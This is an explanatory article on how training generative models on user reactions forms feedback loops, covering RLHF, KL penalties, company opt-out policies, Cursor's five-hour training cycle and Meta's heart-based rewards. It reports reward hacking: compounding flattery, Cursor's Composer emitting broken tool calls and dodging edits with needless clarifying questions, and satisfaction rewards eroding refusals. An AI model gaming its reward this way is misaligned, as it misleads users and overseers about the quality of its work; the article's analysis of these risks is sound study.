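# Feedback loops when generative models are trained on user interactions, and their effect on the information ecosystem

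## How user reactions become training data, and how the loop closes

A generative model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, trains on a large body of examples to produce new text, images or other content. Companies that run chatbots can keep interaction data, meaning records of what people write to the model and how they react to its output, and some companies train the next version of the model on these records. People then react to the new version, the company records those reactions too, and the process repeats. This is a feedback loop because the model's output affects the data used to train later versions.

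Chatbots are now part of the information ecosystem, which consists of the sources, platforms and audiences through which people get and pass on information. If feedback from some users trains a model to answer in a certain way, people who never rated an answer get answers like that too. The pattern spreads beyond the product when users copy the model's text into emails, posts and articles.

### From text prediction to a chatbot

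Developers build a chatbot in stages, starting with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by training on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues any text fluently but has not been trained to answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Instruction fine-tuning corrects this by applying the same next-token training to example conversations in which a good answer follows each question. OpenAI needed roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard around the time of ChatGPT's launch.

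After that comes reinforcement learning (RL), which makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people will receive a response. For training data, they show people two or more responses to the same prompt and record the preferred one. The difference between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If the reward model predicts that 60% of people would choose response A over response B, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and A's score is higher by about 0.4. The chatbot writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot accordingly. Researchers call the chatbot at this stage the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

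Training recipes have grown longer since 2022. According to Lambert, leading models now go through many rounds of training, and a growing part of the reinforcement learning uses math and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. Human preferences are still used where no such check exists, for instance for tone and format.

### Annotators and users

The preferences can come from paid annotators or from the people who use the product. Annotators follow written guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents covering corner cases and priorities. A company can therefore tell them to check facts and mark down pleasant answers that are wrong. Users have no guidelines and react when they feel like it, to whatever pleased or annoyed them. A heart under an answer may mean that it was accurate, that it was funny or that it agreed with the reader. But user reactions cost almost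 nothing and arrive in enormous numbers. A single preference from an annotator costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and a small contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. An early newsletter post, Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, ranked paid feedback above ordinary use in quality and below it in quantity.

A user signal is a measurable reaction that a company takes as evidence of approval. People give explicit signals on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that companies of this kind fine-tune their models on which picture the user selects. Implicit signals are by-products of use, such as continuing the conversation, rephrasing the question, keeping an edit or coming back the next day. *The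 Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) lists several that researchers have tried, including the length of the user's reply and the output of classifiers that estimate satisfaction from the reply.

Implicit signals are easy to misread. A person may close the tab because the answer was useless or because it was complete, and a long reply can show interest or be a complaint. Lambert also objects that developers adopt such measures without asking how they will interact with the model's later training and deployment.

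Experiments on real chat logs have produced mixed results on how much models can learn from these signals. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted feedback from two public collections of conversations and tested whether its content, beyond simple approval or disapproval, improved a model. It helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success with a method that needs no reward model. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer, the model adds a few words after its YES, and the user complains. The method computes the probability of each token in the model's answer with and without the complaint in the prompt. The extra words are less probable with the complaint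 included, so training makes them less likely in future.

Training this way on 14,000 real conversations raised one small model's score from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, but made it slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. A larger model gained less on AlpacaEval and did not get worse elsewhere. The experiment provides limited evidence about feedback loops for two reasons. The logged answers came from older OpenAI models, so it tested only a single update on reactions to other models' answers. Also, about 6,000 of the original 20,000 conversations were dropped because they ended after a single answer, so the method learned nothing from users who left without replying, whether they were satisfied or annoyed.

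### The training loop

Preference data work best when they concern answers from the current model (on-policy data), because models differ in the patterns of their answers. Each update therefore makes the existing data a little less relevant, which gives providers a technical reason to collect new reactions.

The training loop can be written as a repeated update. Let Mₜ be the model in round t:

1. Mₜ produces responses Yₜ to users' prompts.
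2. Users react, and the provider records the reactions Rₜ.
3. The provider trains on both and deploys the result: Mₜ₊₁ = Train(Mₜ, Yₜ, Rₜ).

The reaction data Rₜ contains only reactions to responses that the model Mₜ gave. Users cannot reward an answer they never saw, so when one kind of answer becomes rare, there is also less evidence in its favour.

How far a single round moves the model depends on a brake. With no limit, RL would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to track. The usual brake is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Training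 then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL distance, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Lambert derives the exact solution:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

The formula uses ∝ ("proportional to") because the probabilities must still be scaled to add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(difference in reward / β).

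Flattery, for example, led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user, that users prefer the flattering version in 60% of comparisons, and that β is 1. One update then multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5, from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to about 14%.

If the provider uses the original model as the reference in every round, and users' preferences don't change, each round arrives at the same solution and the share stays the same. If each new model instead becomes the reference for the next round, the factor of 1.5 applies again every time.

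| Rounds completed | Every round tied to the original model | Each new model becomes the next reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 14% | 46% |
| 10 | 14% | 86% |

After ten rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of about 58. Four in ten users still prefer the plain answer, but they now rarely get it. The penalty applied in every round and each step was small, but nothing limited their total.

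Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the general rule that k rounds with a moving reference have the same solution as one round with the penalty reduced from β to β/k. The values of β in the example are also gentle. In their summarisation experiments, they searched values between 0.03 and 0.4, and they note that some recent training recipes omit the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

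A moving reference is not harmful in itself. Ackermann and colleagues compared a run that reset the reference every 200 steps, with β at 0.3, against a run with a fixed reference and β at 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two runs scored similarly on the reward model, as the rule predicts. The run with resets scored significantly higher on a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for people's true preferences. Compounding moves the policy further toward whatever is rewarded, and in that experiment the training reward mostly agreed with the gold model.

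*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations in which the reward model improved from round to round. The gap between measured and true quality shrank, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Starting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, but it reduced flexibility somewhat. A fixed "gold" model stood in for users, so the simulated preferences could not change while the loop ran.

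Real users may tire of flattery, in which case the factor of 1.5 shrinks towards 1 and the growth stops. Or the users who dislike flattery may leave, and those who remain will then rate it even higher on average.

### The wider loop

In the wider loop, model output spreads, changes what people write and believe, and returns as training data. Two more quantities are enough to describe it. Let Uₜ stand for the users, including their tastes, their beliefs and who among them is still using the product, and Wₜ for the text on the web:

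- Uₜ₊₁ = F(Uₜ, Yₜ, Wₜ): users change after reading the model's responses and the web.
- Wₜ₊₁ = G(Wₜ, Yₜ, Uₜ): the web changes as people publish, sometimes with the model's text.
- Mₜ₊₁ = Train(Mₜ, Yₜ, Rₜ, Wₜ): the next model learns from reactions and, at longer intervals, from the changed web, including outputs that people chose to share.

The difficulty is that nobody knows F and G. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should write such functions down anyway, so that they can test and correct their assumptions. In its toy example of a video service, a viewer's attention span halves at every step and then grows by the quality of the video just shown, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If quality stays at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then drops to 0.5, watch time immediately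 falls to 1, then gradually to 0.5 as attention span shrinks. A company that checked only the immediate effect would see two thirds of the eventual loss. The numbers are invented, but the same delay can mislead any provider that judges a new model by its first days in use.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the economy it described. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe the data as a function D(θ) of the deployed model θ, and retraining as repeatedly choosing the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one. In a version of their coin-flip example, an event has a 70% chance if nobody forecasts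 it, and a forecast moves that chance by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to 74%, a retrained forecast of 74% raises it to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the actual chance. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is sufficiently well behaved; otherwise it may never settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare such a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data at that point give no reason to change the model even if a better one exists. In the coin example, a forecast of 83% has a smaller average error than one of 75%, because it pushes the actual chance to about 77%, and a more lopsided event is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call gains of this kind steering, as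 opposed to learning.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) treats the same possibility as a problem of incentives. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data that the learner itself causes. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the clicks are easy to predict. The paper simulates a news site where readers grow more interested in whatever topic they see at the top of the page, and each type of reader visits more or less often depending on how much they like that topic. It compares ordinary training with a version that runs 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaces the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. This selection raised accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further,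 and after a few hundred steps the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The simulation shows that a seemingly neutral change in the training method can strengthen the drift while the stated goal stays the same. It can't show that real readers behave this way, because the drift was built into the simulation. Krueger and colleagues add that training on human feedback has the same weakness, since one way to improve the score is to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

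### How recommender systems differ

Most of the evidence on loops between users and algorithms concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles a person sees. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, reduce the loop to three variables: what people engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think. Stray and colleagues find some evidence for each link. Automated accounts that watch partisan videos tend to be shown more of them. Facebook changed the emotions in users' posts by altering their feeds. People engage somewhat more with material that supports their views. Most of these effects are small or depend on the context. The studies also measure different things, so Stray and colleagues could not combine them into evidence for a complete loop. They expect any such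 loop to level off, since people have limited hours and also hear from friends and family.

A recommender selects from items that already exist. If viewers reward angry videos, the system shows more of them, but the supply grows only when creators notice and decide to make more. A generative model writes the items itself, so when its provider trains on user reactions, one update changes both what people see and what gets made, and the model isn't limited to an existing catalogue. The KL penalty, if the provider uses one, and any tests the provider runs before release limit how far each update can go.

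Recommenders and chatbots also learn from reactions differently. A popular video collects reactions from thousands of viewers, so a recommender can estimate its appeal fairly directly. A chatbot's answer usually goes to one person once, so the provider has to generalise from the answers that people rated to the far larger number that nobody rated. Providers commonly use a reward model for this, and any mistake in the generalisation affects every conversation. Recommenders have also been faster to learn from new reactions. The Interconnects post describes a system from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that trains continuously on live behaviour, whereas most services at that time still retrained in batches. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues would in principle let a chatbot update after every message.

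## What AI companies disclose about training on use

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, examined 28 privacy policies, notices and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. It concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default, and that some offer no clear way to opt out. The evidence on Amazon is thin because its privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, and the finding relies on a notice inside its Nova chatbot about improving "our services, including AI models". The researchers chose the companies from members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and did not include xAI, the developer of Grok.

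### Defaults and opt-outs

Most of the policies in the Stanford analysis date from May 2025. The companies have since revised several of them, but training is still the default. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, data sharing is on by default for the Free plan and the paid Plus and Pro plans.

Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, did not train on customers' chats unless they gave permission, for example by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced new terms for the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the coding agent Claude Code on those plans. Existing users had until 8 October to decide whether to allow training, and after that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Allowing training also extended the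 storage period from 30 days to five years.

Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, and King and colleagues classify it the same way. Under an opt-out system, people who leave the setting alone contribute their chats to training. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists further revisions in January and July 2026, neither of which changed the training choice.

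OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (last updated in October 2026) describe several exceptions to opting out of training.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that stops training on new chats | "Improve the model for everyone" | Model training choice in privacy settings | "Keep activity" |
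| What the company may still use if the user rates an answer | The entire conversation | The entire conversation | The feedback and its context, including the last 24 hours of chats |
| Other uses that continue | "Trusted Access" sessions for sensitive security work | Chats flagged for safety review | Anonymised data made from chats |
| Chats exempt from training | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
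| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default, except on rated chats | No training by default |

At all three companies, rating an answer can override a user's opt-out from training. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-down, the company may use the whole conversation for training. Companies therefore have the broadest permission to train on conversations that include explicit feedback.

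Some policies also expanded in 2026. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of policy changes, recorded a March revision in which Google disclosed that it could train on data from connected apps and on chats that users import from other AI platforms, so a conversation with one company's chatbot can become training data for another's. By November, OpenAI reserved the right to use content from its Trusted Access sessions to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse, even when the user had turned training off.

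Microsoft and Meta differ most in how easily a person can refuse training on their data. Microsoft lets consumers opt out of training on their Copilot conversations at any time. When it introduced this training, it included only people signed in to a Microsoft account and excluded the European Economic Area "until further notice", according to Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*. Meta's 2023 statement *Privacy Matters* announced that the company uses what people share with its AI features to improve its products. King and colleagues found no clear opt-out in Meta's policies. Meta has a form for objecting to AI training on public posts and on interactions with its AI features. BAA Atlas' *Does Meta AI train on your data?* reports that people in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Brazil and some similar jurisdictions can use the form, while users in the United States have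 no equivalent.

Unlike consumers, business customers are usually excluded from training by default. OpenAI does not train on data from its business plans or API unless the organisation opts in. BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* describes the same default for Google Workspace accounts managed by an employer. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, in the version for commercial customers, makes an exception for feedback, though the owner of a team account can disable the rating buttons. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system of privacy. It also affects whose habits the training data reflect, since a law firm with a business account may use a model trained on consumers' chats without contributing its own.

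### What permission to train leaves open

These policies do not show that companies use user reactions as a reward. A company with permission to train on chats can train a model to imitate the good answers in them, use the prompts as test questions, or train a filter for harmful requests. It can also have its own staff judge the answers. Google, for example, says in its notice that human reviewers assess whether Gemini's responses were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality and suggest better ones, which Google uses in training. These trained reviewers can judge a response without considering the user's reaction to it.

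The wording on ratings is just as broad. Anthropic may use feedback to analyse its services, conduct research, study user behaviour and train models. The policy therefore permits using a thumbs-down to find a bug or to lower the score of similar answers in the next training run.

Only technical accounts of training can show that companies use user reactions as a reward. OpenAI has described using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way for ChatGPT, and Meta has published two pipelines that train on user reactions, one for Meta AI and one for its character chatbots. The fastest documented loop is at a company that sells a programming tool.

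### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, Composer, which reads a user's files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains Composer on the reactions of the people using it. Most coding agents learn in simulated environments, where a program can copy the computer quite faithfully but not the person giving instructions. Training on live use removes the need to simulate that person. One cycle runs as follows:

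1. Cursor deploys a checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model, and collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it.
2. Software converts users' responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes.
3. The training algorithm adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
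5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next cycle begins.

The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Even then, the rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

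A short cycle also gives small changes more chances to accumulate. At five hours a round, the ten rounds in the earlier flattery example would take just over two days. Cursor's updates may be far smaller than those in the example. In its post, Cursor does not give a KL penalty or explain whether the reference model changes.

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its code-completion feature, on an even shorter cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that the training led it to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement would then have come from withholding suggestions that people did not want. That helps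 programmers, but it also shows how a model can raise its score by making fewer suggestions.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor ran an A/B test on users of its "Auto" setting, which picks a model for them, and reported three results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

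Users would want all three changes, but the changes are modest, and the post gives no sample size, margin of error or test length. The first two measures resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so the gains on them mainly confirm that training improved what it targeted. Programmers may keep an edit because it is good or because they never looked at it closely. Checking whether the code had more bugs a month later would provide more independent evidence.

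### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

The first case of reward hacking involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so broken calls never earned a negative reward. Composer began to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding at a difficult task, and a success earns +1 while a failure earns −1. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, whereas a broken call earns 0 because Cursor discards the example. Training therefore makes honest attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt is again the better option, at −0.4.

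In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. This was harder to correct because such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous. But under Cursor's reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. The post does not give the new formula.

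Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more flaws to exploit, because every step from data collection to scoring can contain one. They argue that it also makes cheating harder to sustain, because people who need working code are less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. They also see each attempted hack as a way to find a bug in the training process.

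This argument works best when the hack annoys users. A programmer whose agent keeps issuing broken commands will notice that nothing is getting done. Even so, according to the post, monitoring revealed the excess questions, not complaints. The editing rate was easy to measure, and everyone at Cursor could agree that it should not collapse. Flattery would be much harder to catch this way, because it pleases the users whose reactions are supposed to expose it. Tests before release may also miss it if they compare each checkpoint only with the previous one, because many small increases in flattery can each pass.

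Cursor expects user feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users now usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours will get fewer reactions, but each will concern a finished result. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, which would learn from the reactions of narrower groups.

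### Turning a reply into a score

A code editor can record whether a user keeps the code it suggests, but a chatbot's only feedback is often the user's next message. Three research projects have tried to turn these messages into training rewards. Two of them used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that praise is very rare.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used GPT-4o to sort the messages. About 36% of messages after the first in each conversation were renewed attempts that contained feedback or clarification, and under 2% expressed satisfaction. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter definition to 10,000 follow-ups and classed 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. The gap between 36% and 17% shows how much the measured amount of feedback depends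 on the classifier's instructions. Because few replies in either study expressed satisfaction, a model trained on replies learns mainly from complaints.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the total cost of a trip, the answer leaves out the hotel, and the user replies, "You forgot the hotel." Each project would treat this message differently.

WildReward uses people's replies to a chatbot to score its answers. A language model sorts the replies into five levels of satisfaction, and Peng and colleagues drop the neutral ones. Explicit rejection scores 1, error correction 2, positive engagement 3 and explicit satisfaction 4. "You forgot the hotel" corrects an error, so the chatbot's answer gets a 2. The researchers collected about 186,000 scored answers and trained a reward model to predict the score of an answer that nobody has reacted to. The model estimates the probabilities that the score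 would exceed 1, 2 and 3, and adds them to 1. If they are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the reward is 2.5.

The system in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts both a score and a correction from the user's reply. It trains OpenClaw, a personal agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. A judge model scores the reply several times as implying success (+1), failure (−1) or neither (0), and the system uses the majority score. The complaint about the hotel would get −1. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a short hint, here perhaps "include the hotel in the total". The system then trains on the hint by comparing token probabilities with and without it, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues' method does with the user's raw message. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" would get +1 and produce no hint.

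In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, the model responds to the complaint by rewriting its answer to include the hotel, and training treats the rewrite as preferable to the original. For requests without feedback, the study summarises the user's past conversations as a "persona", generates 64 possible answers, and uses an existing reward model to pick the best and worst for that persona. These two answers form a preference pair.

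### What the replies teach

Users often object when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such cases, roughly 0.3% of their data. When they trained a smaller version of WildReward without the correction, its accuracy in preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. On harmless requests, where the right choice was to help, accuracy rose from 72% to 97%. A provider that rewarded raw user satisfaction could therefore unintentionally weaken its model's refusals.

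In WildReward, Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as "positive engagement", a sign of approval, because it shows that the user is involved. But people also ask follow-up questions when an answer is vague or incomplete, so training on this score could reward a model for leaving out something the user will ask about.

In the Meta and Johns Hopkins study, training on unfiltered rewrites raised the model's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 23.4 points after reward models had removed poor examples. Much of the benefit therefore depended on an outside standard of quality. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from the small Llama model they were training, so the users had complained about different text from the text being corrected.

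With filtering, the method worked well on the study's own measures. An AI judge preferred the original Llama model's answers to ChatGPT's in 32.5% of cases, and training on rewrites raised this to 52%. Ten human participants, who each compared 50 pairs of answers, preferred the trained model to the original about 73% of the time. Training with personas reached 51.3% with the AI judge, compared with 47.9% on the same prompts for a run that ignored the personas. Using personas therefore added about three points overall, and about eight on the narrower question of whether an answer suited the user. Data from 1,268 users with a few conversations each was also more useful for training than the same amount of data from ten users.

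WildReward's results support the case for on-policy data. Peng and colleagues used this reward model to train a Llama model on 20,000 prompts. The average across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when the reward model scored new answers from the current policy throughout training, but only to 58.6 when it scored a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. The reward model stayed the same in both runs, so users never reacted to the policy that their feedback had helped to shape.

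OpenClaw-RL did close that loop, although its personal-agent experiments used simulated users. A language model played a student who didn't want homework to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The researchers used simple markers to check whether responses met these preferences. For example, grading had to be at least 100 tokens long, and a friendly comment contained phrases such as "well done!" They counted the sessions until the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

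When all three users trained one shared model, training on both scores and hints took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. When each user had a separate model, the combined method took 15 sessions, about the same as Mem0, a tool that stores notes about the user and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helped because the three users' preferences were related. Sharing also put the teacher's liking for praise into the same weights that wrote and graded the student's homework, whereas a memory tool can keep such a preference in one person's notes.

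## Meta AI and training on heart reactions

The three research projects above scored the words that users wrote in reply. Meta trained on a simpler signal, the heart that people can attach to a message from its chatbot, Meta AI, by pressing and holding the message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe turning hearts into a reward, training two versions of the chatbot on it and testing both on live users. They call the method RLUF to contrast it with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which usually relies on paid annotators.

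### The argument against annotators

Han and colleagues argue that RLHF trains a chatbot towards researchers' idea of a good answer, because researchers write the annotators' guidelines. Users have other goals and values, and at Meta's scale they are the people the chatbot has to satisfy.

Meta researchers had made a similar case two years earlier. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, retrained the public chatbot BlenderBot 3 on its users' conversations and ratings, partly because real users may choose different topics from crowdworkers. When crowdworkers judged the chatbot's messages, they rated 89.7% of those that users had liked as good, but also 82.5% of those with no reaction, so a thumbs-up provided fairly little information. Complaints were more informative, since crowdworkers approved of only 38.4% of the messages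 that users had marked as off topic. Around 30% of participants were hostile or tried to provoke the bot, a problem that is rare with paid annotators.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that whether annotators should resemble users depends on their job. If they only extend the designers' judgement to more cases, they can be expected to think like the designers. If they provide evidence of what a community thinks, or have some authority to decide on its behalf, they should be a rough cross-section of it. Meta's objection holds only if annotators are supposed to speak for users. But the people who give hearts are not a cross-section of users either. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, and those messages cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the chatbot.

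### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and connected to long-term satisfaction. Hearts are rare, but Meta AI has enough traffic to collect many of them. To check the connection to satisfaction, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They controlled for several differences between users, including how many prompts each sent on the first day.

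A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. For thumbs-up, the same difference was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down, with 7% lower odds.

These effects are smaller than they sound. If 30% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds raises the figure to 31.6%. That increase is for a difference of 10 percentage points in the heart rate, which is a hundred times the average rate. Meta's most heavily trained version later raised the rate by 0.028 points, which the regression would associate with about 0.02% higher odds of staying. The correlation may not be causal, since people who like the chatbot from the start will probably both give hearts and come back. Hearts may well identify satisfied users, but the regression gives almost no reason to expect that a chatbot that gets more hearts will keep more people.

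### Predicting a heart

Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a message will get a heart. Its inputs are the message, the user's latest prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The training set contained one million examples, labelled 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of them would have had hearts, so the researchers oversampled hearts to make up 10% of the data. This inflates the estimates, but the model can still rank messages correctly. On 5,000 later conversations, it gave a message with a heart a higher score than one without in about 85% of pairs.

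Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that a label of 0 is ambiguous, because a missing reaction is not a dislike and some kinds of answer draw reactions more readily than others. Suppose users are equally pleased with a recipe and a kind farewell, but pleased users give a heart to one recipe in 2,000 and one farewell in 200. Farewells then get ten times as many hearts for the same satisfaction, and a model trained on the labels will score them higher. The paper proposes estimating separately how likely the user was to be pleased and how likely the user was to react at all. This worked in the paper's experiments, which simulated missing reactions using datasets with known preferences.

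Each heart also applies to only one answer, whereas annotators compare answers directly. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by taking a public set of paired answers, discarding one answer from each pair and training a reward model on the rest. The model was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two answers. In that experiment, however, someone had actually rejected every answer labelled 0.

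The strongest evidence for the heart model comes from ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot. The researchers used the model to score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average score with the change in hearts when Meta tested that version on users. The correlation was 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta can use the score to block a release that would reduce hearts, as long as it also checks helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. None of the ten versions had trained directly on hearts, so the correlation shows that the score works as a measurement, but a chatbot that trains on the score can also exploit its errors.

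### Three rewards and three weightings

Meta combined the reward model for heart reactions with two others, one that predicted which answers annotators would find more helpful and one that penalised unsafe answers. The method for combining them came from *The Perfect Blend* by Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024). They argue against adding all the rewards into one score, because a mixture of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary requests but still produce risky answers to dangerous ones. They therefore sort the prompts by task and give each group its own reward.

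In Meta's experiment, the heart model scored answers to prompts from real users, the safety model scored answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful output, and the helpfulness model scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems. The chatbot, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Each run also penalized divergence from the original model, using a KL penalty. The researchers weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in every run, and hearts at 0 (baseline), 0.1 (moderate) or 0.3 (aggressive).

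The researchers then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The heart figures in the table come from this live test. The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of prompts that they ran offline.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
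| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The 28% increase is well supported, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with an interval from 0.7% to 19%. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned users, not individual prompts, to each version. If some people give many hearts and most give none, the true interval is wider and could include zero.

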